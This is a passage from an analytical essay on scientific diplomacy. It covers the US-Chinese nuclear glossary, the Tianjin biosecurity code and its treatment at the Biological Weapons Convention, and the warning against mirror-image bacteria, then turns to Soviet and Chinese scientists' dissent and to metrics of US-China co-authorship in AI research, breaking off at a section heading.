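Politics also slowed the work. Physics Today's *US China settle on nuclear terms* reports that the Chinese team at first rejected "assassin's mace", an American name for a supposed Chinese plan to defeat a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow. The team called it American jargon but accepted it after learning that Jiang Zemin, a former Chinese president, had used the term in a speech. Other definitions could affect what a treaty allows. Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008)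 gives the example of what counts as a nuclear explosion, which governments still disagree about. Hecker recommends seeking a common definition of a "zero-yield" test, after an American official accused China in February 2026 of carrying out very small nuclear tests.

General Qian led the final Chinese review of the glossary, and the US Department of Energy paid for the American work. Both sides thus supported a glossary of a thousand definitions, which did not require either to admit anything, although they could not agree on one sentence about their past cooperation. The National Academies say this work led to an official glossary that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France presented in 2015. American and Chinese experts have since tried the same approach with AI terms.

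### Contacts after the laboratory programme

Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and continued to meet Chinese weapons scientists at workshops outside the laboratory programme. After 2013 the Chinese government severely restricted their foreign travel, so most of the meetings took place in China. The Pentagon also spent about $5 million over 15 years on an unofficial nuclear dialogue. CGSR, a research centre at Livermore, reports that the Pentagon stopped funding it in 2019 because fewer Chinese were taking part and Beijing would not agree to official talks.

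China's weapons academy has worked with the Russian weapons laboratories since the early 1990s. In June 2020 its president sent medical supplies to the Russian laboratories' home cities, with a letter about their long friendship. Hecker's review of Russian sources found much joint science relevant to nuclear weapons and occasional seminars on arms control, but little joint work on protecting nuclear material or controlling exports.

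## Codes for dangerous biology drafted by American and Chinese scientists

In 2021 American and Chinese biosecurity experts agreed on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, ten principles for preventing the misuse of biological research. The guidelines are closer to a norm than the glossary of a thousand definitions agreed on by the two countries' nuclear experts, because they set out how scientists should act. Both governments supported the drafting, although they were quarrelling over the origins of Covid-19 at the time. Five years later the United States wanted to delete the guidelines from a draft report on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

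### From a Chinese proposal to a joint text

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2006 that codes of conduct could make scientists more aware of the risks of their work. A presentation published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021) traces China's interest in such codes to a paper China submitted in 2008. In 2015 China proposed a model code for biologists, and Pakistan joined as co-sponsor. Experts at Tianjin University wrote a nine-point draft, which the two governments submitted to the treaty's review conference in November 2016 as their *Proposal for the development of a model code of conduct* (2016).

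In June 2018 the university, the Chinese foreign ministry and the treaty's secretariat held an international workshop in Tianjin. Wang, Song and Zhang (2021), who all work at the university, recall in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* that Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, a former chair of BWC meetings, suggested naming the code after the city. The university was close to the government. The United Nations (2018) lists a Zhang Weiwen of the Ministry of Science and Technology in China's delegation to a BWC meeting that year. He is probably the Tianjin scientist of that name who helped write the guidelines.

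In January 2021 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre at an American university, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 science academies, joined the drafting. They discussed drafts with outside experts at online workshops on 8 April and 26 May. The Center's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* reports that 21 experts from 15 countries attended the first workshop, while Wang and colleagues say 16 countries. A letter China later sent to the United Nations mentions scientists from 21 countries, possibly because the number of experts was mistaken for the number of countries.

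The drafters also borrowed from a code for chemists, the Hague Ethical Guidelines, and from the academies' 2005 statement on biosecurity. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, the drafters worked "in close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. The partnership endorsed the guidelines that July.

### The ten principles

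The final text, which China sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang 2021), can be summarised as follows:

1. Scientists should respect human life and use biology for peaceful purposes.
2. They should know and obey the relevant national and international law, including the ban on biological weapons.
3. They should act with integrity and be aware that others could use their work to develop weapons.
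4. They should protect the people and animals they study.
5. They should consider security risks at every stage of research, and their institutions should have oversight rules.
6. Staff at all levels should receive training, and scientists should have regular training in ethics.
7. Scientists and journals should balance the benefits of publishing a result against the harm it could do.
8. Scientists should explain benefits and risks to the public.
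9. Institutions, including funders and regulators, should make sure that nobody uses their expertise or equipment for harmful purposes.
10. Scientists should cooperate internationally and offer help against biological threats.

*The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), a paper by China and Pakistan, has a footnote that defines "scientists" broadly enough to include company researchers, project managers and people who fund or teach biology.

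Much of this was already in the 2016 draft, but the drafters made some important changes:

| Subject | 2016 draft | 2021 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Scientists "shall follow" the code | Scientists, institutions and governments are "encouraged to incorporate elements" |
| Biological weapons | Only in the introduction | In the introduction and in the principles on law and on responsible research |
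| Publication | Restrict or stop the spread of results that non-state groups might abuse or that threaten public health | Balance benefits against harm |
| Oversight | Real-time monitoring, an independent risk committee and review before publication | "Appropriate mechanisms" to monitor and reduce risks |
| Public information | Remove public panic; oppose invented incidents and media hype | Give facts and address concerns |
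| Training of scientists | No separate rule | A separate principle |

The 2021 guidelines are clearer about weapons than the 2016 draft. The draft's rule on publication mentioned misuse by "non-state" groups but not by governments, which have run by far the largest biological weapons programmes. The guidelines cover deliberate misuse by anyone. The drafters also replaced Beijing's phrase "Community of Shared Future for Mankind" with a reference to the United Nations' development goals.

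But the text also lost its most specific requirements. An outsider could have checked whether an institute had the independent risk committee called for in the earlier draft, whereas it is much harder to check whether its mechanisms are "appropriate". The unofficial English translation of the 2016 draft called for a "censorship mechanism" for publications, which would have alarmed many Western scientists, although the Chinese word, *shenhe*, is closer to "review". The drafters do not explain in their published accounts who asked for which change, so the weaker wording may not have come from the American side.

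### Agreement during the quarrel over Covid-19

The political timing was bad. In April 2021, the month of the first workshop, the State Department reported concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions. In late August American intelligence agencies published a summary of their findings on Covid-19, in which they judged that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon but disagreed about whether the pandemic had begun with an infected animal or a laboratory incident. A week later China presented the guidelines to the BWC's members in Geneva.

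Agreement was probably easier because the guidelines concern the deliberate misuse of biology, while the main dispute about Covid-19 was over a possible accident. The closing paragraph calls unintentional harm "equally important and closely intertwined", but the ten principles contain little about laboratory accidents. In 2021 readers could easily have taken a detailed code on that subject as a judgment on the laboratories in Wuhan. The guidelines also apply to future conduct everywhere, so neither government had to admit anything or withdraw an accusation.

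It also helped that a university, a research centre and a network of academies wrote the text, because the State Department could then support it without signing anything with the Chinese government. The arrangement resembled the Track II talks of the Cold War, except that both foreign ministries stayed in close contact with the drafters.

To reach agreement, the drafters accepted a text that is voluntary and general and has no list of forbidden experiments. Suppose two laboratories want to alter a bird flu virus to find out whether it could spread among mammals. Both consider the security risks, as the fifth principle requires. One decides the experiment is too dangerous. The other goes ahead, weighs benefits against harm and publishes its full method because vaccine makers might need it. Both can claim to have followed the guidelines, and the BWC has no inspectors to dispute the claim.

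Violations of a more specific norm are easier to recognise. When a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies, his colleagues at home and abroad could recognise a violation without debating whether he had balanced benefits against harm. The Tianjin guidelines would also have been a weak defence against a programme like the secret Soviet one, in which officers told biologists that they were only responding to an American threat.

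The case for general principles is reasonable, however. Wang and colleagues point out that many institutions have no code covering the misuse of biology, and offer the guidelines for each to adapt. A university that has never considered the problem may gain more from a short checklist than from a ban on experiments it could not perform anyway. Scientists in rich countries with existing rules would gain less. The Royal Netherlands Academy, for example, has had a biosecurity code since 2007.

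### Endorsements and adoption by states

The InterAcademy Partnership's steering committee endorsed the guidelines on behalf of the member academies and encouraged them to work the guidelines into their own codes. The endorsement was weaker than it sounds, because an academy could belong to the endorsing network without doing anything itself.

China and Pakistan then asked the BWC's members to endorse the text at their next review conference. Their *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) also proposed that members share their experience of spreading the guidelines and report the results to the following conference. The two countries invited every state to co-sponsor the paper, but only Brazil had joined them when they resubmitted it in April 2022.

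Support for the guidelines was much broader than the list of sponsors suggests. At the conference in November and December 2022, the United States argued for endorsing them, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) urged all the members to agree. The Chinese foreign ministry sponsored an event to promote them, which Tianjin University organised with the Johns Hopkins centre and the InterAcademy Partnership. Yet the final document does not mention the guidelines. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), by the biological weapons analyst Richard Guthrie, lists endorsement among several popular proposals that negotiators removed to try to reach consensus. The conference took place amid Russian allegations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and members could not even agree on their usual review of the treaty's articles.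 *What's Next?* (2023), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls the loss of the guidelines unfortunate.

The conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty, and the wording proposed there on the guidelines grew progressively weaker. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), states would "welcome" them as "one of the useful models for voluntary use". CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that in December the United States said it could not agree to a paragraph endorsing only these guidelines. On 17 August 2026, the United States proposed deleting the sentence. According to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026), Iran suggested that the group only "take note" of the guidelines, and China replied that it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

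The working group decides by consensus, so a single member can block the sentence. The group's last scheduled session before the 2027 review conference is from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Even provisionally agreed wording binds nobody unless members accept the whole report.

China has had more success in its own region. In November 2025, China and Malaysia held a workshop in Guangzhou for participants from eleven countries, ten of them in Southeast Asia. Their *Co-chairs Summary of the Second Regional Workshop* (2025) reports that the participants endorsed the guidelines "as a practical model".

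None of these endorsements is evidence that a laboratory has changed its practices. The Guangzhou summary names no institution that has rewritten its rules. The reports that China and Pakistan proposed in 2021 might have provided such information, but the 2022 conference dropped both the proposal and the endorsement. Use of the Tianjin guidelines would be hard to trace anyway, because an institution can adopt a few "elements" without mentioning Tianjin, and some older codes contained similar principles. A university's rules from before and after it adopted the guidelines would be good evidence, and a committee's decision to refuse or change an experiment, with its reasons, would be better.

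### Whose guidelines they are

A sceptic could say that codes like this are a form of diplomacy, and that the scientists served as respectable authors for guidelines their governments wanted. The way the two governments described the guidelines gives this view considerable support.

*China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* (Bugos, 2021) quotes both governments. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson presented the guidelines as proof that countries could solve global problems through "inclusiveness, pragmatism, science, and cooperation". The State Department called the academies' endorsement "an excellent first step" towards making scientific institutions aware of the guidelines, and did not comment on China's presentation of them in Geneva. So China treated the text as something for states to adopt, while the United States treated it as advice to institutions.

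China also claimed more of the credit over time. In its 2021 letter to the United Nations, it named Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins centre as the developers. In December 2022, the state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported, the foreign ministry described the guidelines as "put forward by China" and mentioned them alongside President Xi Jinping's international security programme, the Global Security Initiative. The claim was partly fair, because the proposal had begun in China. But it made American support more awkward, because a State Department official who had backed a joint academic project would now seem to be backing Chinese foreign policy.

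China also had wider aims in this field. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the code as one of two initiatives it put forward at the 2016 review conference, along with a regime for biological export controls and international cooperation. Developing countries have long complained that export controls deny them technology, and a state that sponsors a code for responsible scientists may find it easier to argue that its own scientists deserve access. That aim is legitimate but has little to do with whether anyone refrains from a dangerous experiment.

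The American reversal is even better evidence for the sceptic. Between 2022 and 2025 the United States went from advocating endorsement to refusing it, although the text had not changed. Guthrie cites the change as a reminder that domestic politics affects positions on the BWC. The stated objection, that the paragraph named no other guidelines, was reasonable, but adding the Hague guidelines or another code would have met it. By August 2026 the Americans preferred to delete the sentence.

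Diplomatic motives do not make the norm false, however, and the scientists seem to have contributed to its substance. The 2021 text adds biological weapons to principles that had not mentioned them and drops the instruction for scientists to calm public panic. These changes made the code better at preventing misuse and less distinctively Chinese. The sceptic is therefore more convincing about what governments did with the guidelines than about how experts wrote them. There would be stronger evidence of independence if the Johns Hopkins centre or Tianjin University had publicly opposed its own government over the text, but neither needed to in 2021 and 2022 because both governments supported it.

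### The warning against mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists made a much more specific call for restraint. Writing in the journal *Science*, they warned against creating mirror-image bacteria.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove, but life uses only one form of most of them. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" building blocks, while DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. Chemists can make the opposite versions of individual molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be a whole organism made of these reversed molecules.

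Such a bacterium might be extremely dangerous because living things defend themselves partly by recognising the shapes of molecules and cutting them up. Human immune systems and the defences of animals and plants could fail to respond properly to the mirror versions. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. If it found enough food, it might spread through the environment with little to stop it. Nobody was close to making one, and the signers thought it would take at least a decade. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for the attempt.

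The signers included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Another, the American biologist Katarzyna Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal, which is better evidence of sincerity than a signature. Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University and Thomas Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins centre, also signed. People from the institutions that wrote the Tianjin guidelines thus agreed on a definite prohibition when no government had to approve the wording.

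Restraint was also easier to ask for with mirror bacteria because no country had one to give up. An organism that might infect everyone would also make a poor weapon, since it could infect the attacker's own population. The signers could make their request before any army or company had come to depend on the research. Restraint is harder with altered flu viruses, because laboratories already make them and some scientists consider the work useful for public health.

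The disagreement has mostly been about how early to stop research. Zhu Ting of Westlake University in Hangzhou, a leading researcher in mirror-image molecular biology, did not sign the warning. His group has built mirror-image enzymes that copy mirror-image DNA, and has worked towards a mirror-image ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell. Natural enzymes cannot easily break down mirror molecules, so they could be used in long-lasting drugs or to store data. In a 2025 *Nature* essay, Zhu argued against holding back research on these molecules, which cannot reproduce. He distinguished them from mirror organisms, which he considered a distant prospect.

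The line is hard to draw for a mirror ribosome, which could produce mirror proteins for medicine far more cheaply than chemists can but would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. Zhu's view calls for some caution because his laboratory would lose more than most from an early limit, though he also knows the technical obstacles better than most of the signers do. Some Western chemists also thought the warning premature, and several Chinese biologists signed it, which suggests that the dispute is mainly scientific rather than national.

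Scientists discussed possible limits on mirror biology at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and by 2026 the subject had reached the BWC. UNODA's programme for the working group's August session lists a technical briefing on it for diplomats, organised by Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins centre. The briefing was on 18 August, the day after the United States had proposed deleting the Tianjin guidelines from the report. The speakers, who included Inglesby, Zhang and Gjorgjinski, were to consider whether members could track mirror research through the reports they already exchange, or through a scientific review body that they had not yet agreed to create.

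## Whether scientists in authoritarian states can make commitments of their own

The Chinese biologists who signed the warning against mirror-image bacteria could promise not to make such bacteria themselves, but they could not make that promise for a military laboratory. Foreigners also could not be sure that the biologists would have signed if their government had objected. Colleagues abroad have more reason to trust a scientist's commitment if the scientist can refuse to work on a weapon, advise the country's rulers candidly about it, criticise it in public and report a violation. Individual scientists in the Soviet Union, Russia and China have done each of these things. Some suffered greatly for it, and only a few changed what their governments did.

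### Refusing to work on a weapon

The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked Stalin in late 1945 to release him from the Soviet atomic bomb project after quarrelling with Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran it. Stalin agreed, but in 1946 Kapitsa lost the institute he had founded, and he spent years doing experiments in a makeshift laboratory at his country house. So a famous scientist could leave the project even under Stalin. But Kapitsa objected mainly to how Beria ran it, and the project produced a bomb without him in 1949.

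Forty years later, a less famous scientist could also leave if he kept quiet. In *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, a polemical defence of Russian dissidents, Waller tells the story of Andrei Zheleznyakov, a chemist who fell ill when a new nerve agent leaked during a test in Moscow. The KGB told his doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage. He received a disability pension on condition that he stay silent, which he did for five years.

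One scientist's refusal rarely stops a programme, because the government can usually find somebody else. Biopreparat, the front organisation for the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists. A promise to refuse such work would have mattered more coming from the few who were hard to replace.

### Advising the rulers

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, could reach people whom most scientists never met. In July 1961 he passed Khrushchev a note arguing against new nuclear tests. Khrushchev told him in front of other officials to leave politics to the politicians, and the tests resumed, but Sakharov kept his job. He later urged the minister in charge of nuclear weapons to revive an American idea to ban all tests except those underground, and the American and Soviet governments agreed on such a treaty in 1963. Sakharov was proud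 of his part in it, but Khrushchev already knew about the idea.

Soviet scientists also advised their leaders on missile defence for two decades, and some of the records are now open. Velikhov's *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* describes how colleagues helped defeat several Soviet proposals. In the late 1960s designers began work on lasers and particle beams to destroy incoming warheads. Artsimovich led the opposition, and Yuli Khariton, a senior weapons scientist, insisted on sending the government a written critique. The government stopped the work around 1972. In about 1980 the rocket designer Vladimir Chelomei took a plan for interceptors in space directly to Brezhnev. The government rejected it after a tense review chaired by a deputy defence minister.

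In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a research programme on defences against Soviet missiles. Members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences discussed it less than a month later. Velikhov admits that they could not use all their arguments, because of secrecy rules and because the government had not yet taken a position. According to *The Strategic Offense Initiative* in Physics Today, Soviet scientists soon pointed out that decoys and faster rockets could probably defeat the American system, so there was little reason to copy it. Velikhov believes that their advice had some influence on the leadership's decision to look for cheaper countermeasures.

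Archival records make the advice look less effective. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Central Committee adviser. An official commission under Velikhov concluded that prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry still pushed for its own version of SDI, and on 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes, one on ground-based defences and one on weapons in space. The programmes were to provide the technical basis for a missile defence by 1995, though the government did not commit to deploying one. The sceptics may even have helped the industry, because their internal reports recommended continuing research on beams. Podvig finds that fears of upsetting the nuclear balance played essentially no role, since the industry did not normally consider such things.

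In December 1985, five months after the secret decision, Velikhov told reporters that "we are not getting involved in any adventures" like Star Wars (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*). He had chaired the commission, so he probably knew something about the new programmes. His statement was defensible because the leadership had approved research but not deployment, but a foreign colleague would have taken it to mean more. A scientist may give rulers candid advice and still be unable to tell foreigners what the rulers did with it.

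The following March Gorbachev asked his advisers whether they should be less afraid of SDI. Podvig finds that the Soviet Union then concentrated on missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could overcome an American defence, roughly as the scientists had recommended. The scientists probably helped to prevent the most expensive kind of imitation of SDI, but Velikhov's account leaves out how far the Soviet Union had gone in imitating it.

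### Speaking in public

In 1967 Sakharov asked the party leadership for permission to publish an argument for a joint halt to missile defences. The leadership refused, although Soviet scientists were making much the same argument in private talks with Americans. The next year the New York Times printed an essay of his on peace and intellectual freedom, and he lost his access to secret work. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He stayed there for almost seven years.

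Most of Sakharov's colleagues did not defend him in public. Forty members of the Academy, including Ovchinnikov, signed a letter against him in the party newspaper in 1973, though Kapitsa refused to sign. The Academy never expelled Sakharov. Expulsion would have required a secret ballot, which the leadership may have doubted it would win.

Chinese scientists had more room to speak when He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Within a day, 122 of them published an open letter on the social network Weibo. They called the experiment crazy, said it had badly damaged the reputation of Chinese science, and urged the authorities to act. The website of the Communist Party's newspaper had just praised the experiment as a breakthrough, in an article it later deleted, so the signers probably wrote without instructions.

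However, they took only a limited risk, because they were criticising one man, whose experiment broke official guidelines from 2003, and they appealed to national pride. The science ministry suspended He's work, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison after a closed trial. In 2021 the government adopted the norm the scientists wanted and made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos. But the official investigators released only a brief summary, which blamed He for evading supervision, so outsiders could not check whether any officials had known about the experiment.

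China's official scientific bodies also condemned He, and the China Association for Science and Technology, an umbrella body for more than 200 learned societies, withdrew his nomination for a prize. The association accepts the Party's leadership in its charter. The Chinese Academy of Sciences belongs to the state, and its president usually leads its Party group as well.

Statements from these bodies are weak evidence of what individual scientists believe, because a member who disagreed could not easily say so. They are better evidence of what the leadership will accept, since a body under Party control is unlikely to announce a position the leadership opposes. Foreigners can learn more about the scientists but less about the state from an unofficial letter. This difference also matters when Chinese researchers sign statements on AI.

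### Reporting a violation

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, ran counterintelligence at a secret Moscow institute that developed nerve agents. He knew the institute was working on Novichok, a new and extremely poisonous group of these agents, while the government was telling other countries that it had stopped making chemical weapons. According to Outskirts Press' *Biography of Dr. Vil Mirzayanov*, he first raised the matter inside the institute, without success. In 1991 he hinted at the programme in a short newspaper article that only his employer and the KGB noticed. He lost his job the following February, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

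In September 1992 Mirzayanov and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, described the programme in the weekly Moscow News. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October and held him for less than two weeks. Waller reports that the prime minister then signed a secret decree that retroactively made Mirzayanov's disclosures a crime. When the closed trial began in January 1994, Mirzayanov refused to attend and went back to jail for about a month. According to the Iofe Foundation's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*, the acting prosecutor general closed the case on 11 March because Mirzayanov had committed no crime.

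Pressure from abroad probably mattered a great deal. The American government protested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994), and Joshua Lederberg, who had once believed the Soviet doctors about Sverdlovsk, called for an end to the prosecution. David Wise, in a newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1994), attributed the outcome largely to Western pressure. Russian courts helped Mirzayanov less. He sued for damages and won (The Moscow Times, *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov*), but a court overturned the award (The Moscow Times, *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*).

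Other scientists at the weapons laboratories may have agreed with Mirzayanov, but it is hard to tell. When Vladimir Petrenko, a former army officer and local councillor, spoke up for him, the heads of a military laboratory in Shikhany assembled the staff to vote on removing Petrenko's immunity from prosecution. According to Waller, the laboratory reported that every scientist had voted against Petrenko, while his supporters said that 800 of the 1,100 voters had backed him.

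Mirzayanov also had advantages that Soviet scientists had lacked. By 1992 Moscow newspapers were willing to print his story, and Russia's president wanted American goodwill. Three years earlier, Pasechnik had to defect before he could reveal what he knew about germ weapons. Yet even after Mirzayanov's disclosure, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Russia signed in January 1993, did not name the Novichok agents in its lists of chemicals until after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

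In China the military surgeon Jiang Yanyong had more success in April 2003, when he told foreign journalists that Beijing was hiding cases of the lung disease SARS. Within weeks the health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts. Patients in known hospitals are much easier to find than a formula in a secret laboratory. The authorities still detained Jiang in 2004, after he criticised the Tiananmen Square killings.

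### Evangelista's argument about strong states

These cases suggest that a scientist's influence in a closed state depends almost entirely on whether a leader wants to listen. The political scientist Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, turns this into a general argument about the Soviet Union and Russia. The political scientist Checkel (1999), in *Institutional Dynamics in Collapsing Empires*, adds an explanation of why the results may not last. Put together, the argument has five steps:

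1. A few people at the top of a centralised state make security policy and control who can speak to them, so most scientists cannot reach them.
2. A leader who wants new ideas can let a few scientists in.
3. If the leader accepts their idea, it can become policy quickly, because other institutions have little power to block it.
4. The leader then has little reason to build an institution that will defend the policy, so it can disappear just as quickly when the leader changes course or loses power.
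5. If the state opens up, many more people can reach the leadership, but each of them has less lasting influence.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. In January 1960 the president of the Soviet Academy had to ask the Central Committee before sending scientists to a Pugwash meeting on a test ban. Western ideas also needed several intermediaries. *Beyond pleasant lunches* (Knight, 2026) follows the work of Lutz Unterseher, a West German who designed armies that could defend territory but not easily invade it. A Soviet diplomat took him to lunch in January 1987 and asked for his unpublished papers. Andrei Kokoshin, deputy director of a Moscow institute that advised the leadership, later said that Unterseher had influenced him. Kokoshin and a Soviet general also revived the work of a Russian strategist of the 1920s who had argued for defence, which made the idea easier for Soviet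 officers to accept.

In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Knight, a friend of Unterseher's, believes the papers probably influenced the details but found no clear evidence that Kokoshin briefed Gorbachev himself. The speed of Gorbachev's decision fits the third step, as does the government's approval of Velikhov's seismic project within days. But in 1985 the leadership also approved the defence industry's missile defence research. Centralisation can speed up a decision for a weapon as easily as one against it, and the argument gives no way to predict which a leader will choose.

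Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing supports the fourth step. He announced it on his own authority in 1985. The United States did not join, and he resumed testing in February 1987. Checkel finds the same weakness in Gorbachev's wider foreign policy. He and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, relied on orders and personal appointments and did not turn the Foreign Ministry into a lasting advocate of their ideas. The chapter *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* opens with Shevardnadze's later remark that directives work only where people share interests with the centre or feel "bonds of obedience and fear". The leaders lost much of their ability to carry out a promise once that fear had gone.

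The record after 1989 partly supports the last step. Young researchers in Moscow were amazed at how easily they could meet policymakers, while Georgii Arbatov, who had advised Brezhnev and Gorbachev, complained of the confusion. Checkel concludes that individual academics had less influence on policy than before. Evangelista notes that the American scientists who had worked with Velikhov on a test ban gained influence under President Clinton as their Russian partners lost it.

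But openness also gave people outside the scientific elite a way to stop nuclear tests. A mass movement in Kazakhstan campaigned against the Semipalatinsk test site, which the republic's president closed in August 1991. Yeltsin maintained a moratorium on Russian tests, so the policy that scientists had wanted survived even though they had lost much of their access.

### How scientists in democracies are bound too

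A Russian or Chinese scientist could fairly reply that Western colleagues are not free either. Americans with a security clearance may not reveal classified work, company researchers sign confidentiality agreements, and funders can end a grant. Scientists may also need an export licence to share technical data with foreigners. In 1949 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 he lost his clearance. Scientists also stay silent when no government threatens them. The American Nobel laureate Craig Mello knew for months about a pregnancy from He Jiankui's experiment with gene-edited embryos, and he objected privately but did not tell the public.

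One remaining difference is in the courts. An American who revealed a secret weapons programme might well go to prison, but the US constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws like the decree used against Mirzayanov. Sakharov never had a trial, whereas a judge examined the case against Wen Ho Lee and apologised to him.

Leaving is also easier for scientists in democracies. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, but he returned to Britain and later ran Pugwash. Kapitsa worked in Cambridge until 1934, when he visited the Soviet Union and the government refused to let him go back. It also refused to let Sakharov travel to Oslo to collect his Nobel Peace Prize in 1975.

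Dissenters in a democracy can also organise and use the press. Oppenheimer remained director of a research institute in Princeton, and colleagues protested publicly on his behalf. In 1986 American scientists used private money to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, although their own government opposed a test ban. Evangelista points out that senior officials disliked the project but had little effect on it, because lower-level officials handled the export licences and visas under their ordinary rules. On the Soviet side, Velikhov could not have gone ahead for long if Gorbachev had opposed the project.

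### Promises that do not depend on independence

CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) finds that nuclear cooperation between great powers is more likely to last when cheating is hard to conceal. The same is true of promises by scientists who depend on their government. A Soviet promise to stop large nuclear tests could be credible even if Soviet seismologists could not speak freely, because seismologists abroad would record a breach.

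Outsiders can also detect violations of a few promises that scientists can make themselves. If American and Chinese biologists agree not to publish a dangerous method, anyone who reads the journals can see a violation. If an institute promises to admit foreign colleagues, they will know when it turns them away. But a lack of papers doesn't prove that the work has stopped, since a government may forbid publication to keep the method for itself. Visitors may also see only the laboratories that their hosts choose.

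A promise to argue for restraint at home is harder to check, but it may still be sincere and useful. Foreign colleagues can ask whether the person has met the relevant officials and watch whether policy changes. But the missile defence records suggest that even a well-connected adviser may lose the argument and be unable to say so.

Foreigners have the most reason to doubt scientists who assure them that their country has no secret weapons programme, or that its scientists would report one. Those scientists may not know about the programme, and most of the Soviet biologists who met Lederberg in 1986 probably did not know about theirs. Scientists who do know may face prison for talking, as Mirzayanov did twice in Russia, even though the country had just become freer.

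## Co-authorship, training and migration among American and Chinese AI researchers

American and Chinese AI researchers have far more contact with each other than the American and Soviet scientists who worked on arms control did. They publish together every year, and many of the leading researchers in American laboratories earned their undergraduate degrees in China. These ties are good evidence that the two groups share methods, but much weaker evidence that they agree about what AI developers should hold back.

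### Two ways of measuring joint work

The United States and China have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number has risen steadily since the 1990s. These counts come from *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026), which analysed about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. The US–China pair also had the largest share of international collaboration in papers from 13 leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, at about 12.4 per cent, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

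But large countries appear together in many papers because they publish so much. Gallo and colleagues use France's partners as an example. In 2021 Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues, while Tunisian researchers wrote only 52. Yet France accounted for about 5 per cent of Italy's 3,630 international collaborations that year and almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's 352. France therefore matters more to AI research in Tunisia than in Italy, despite the smaller number of joint papers.

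To correct for size, the researchers compare the real network of countries with random ones. For each year they:

1. Count the joint papers for every pair of countries.
2. Record how many partner countries each country has, and how many collaborations in total.
3. Generate 500 random networks that keep both figures the same for every country, on average, but otherwise shuffle who works with whom. This is the null model.
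4. Average each pair's joint papers over the 500 networks, which gives the expected number.
5. Calculate a z-score, z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation, where the standard deviation measures how much the pair's number varies from one random network to another.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the random networks gave Tunisia and France an average of 18 joint papers, with a standard deviation of 17. The real total of 52 would then have a z-score of (52 − 18) / 17 = 2. The researchers call a tie significant when its z-score is above 2, so this one would not qualify.

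Measured this way, the United States and China write fewer papers together and cite each other less than their totals would predict, and both gaps have been widening since about 2000. The number of joint papers kept growing, but the expected number grew faster. Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours and old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The United States and China had no significant tie with each other.

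### Does the model suit two very large countries?

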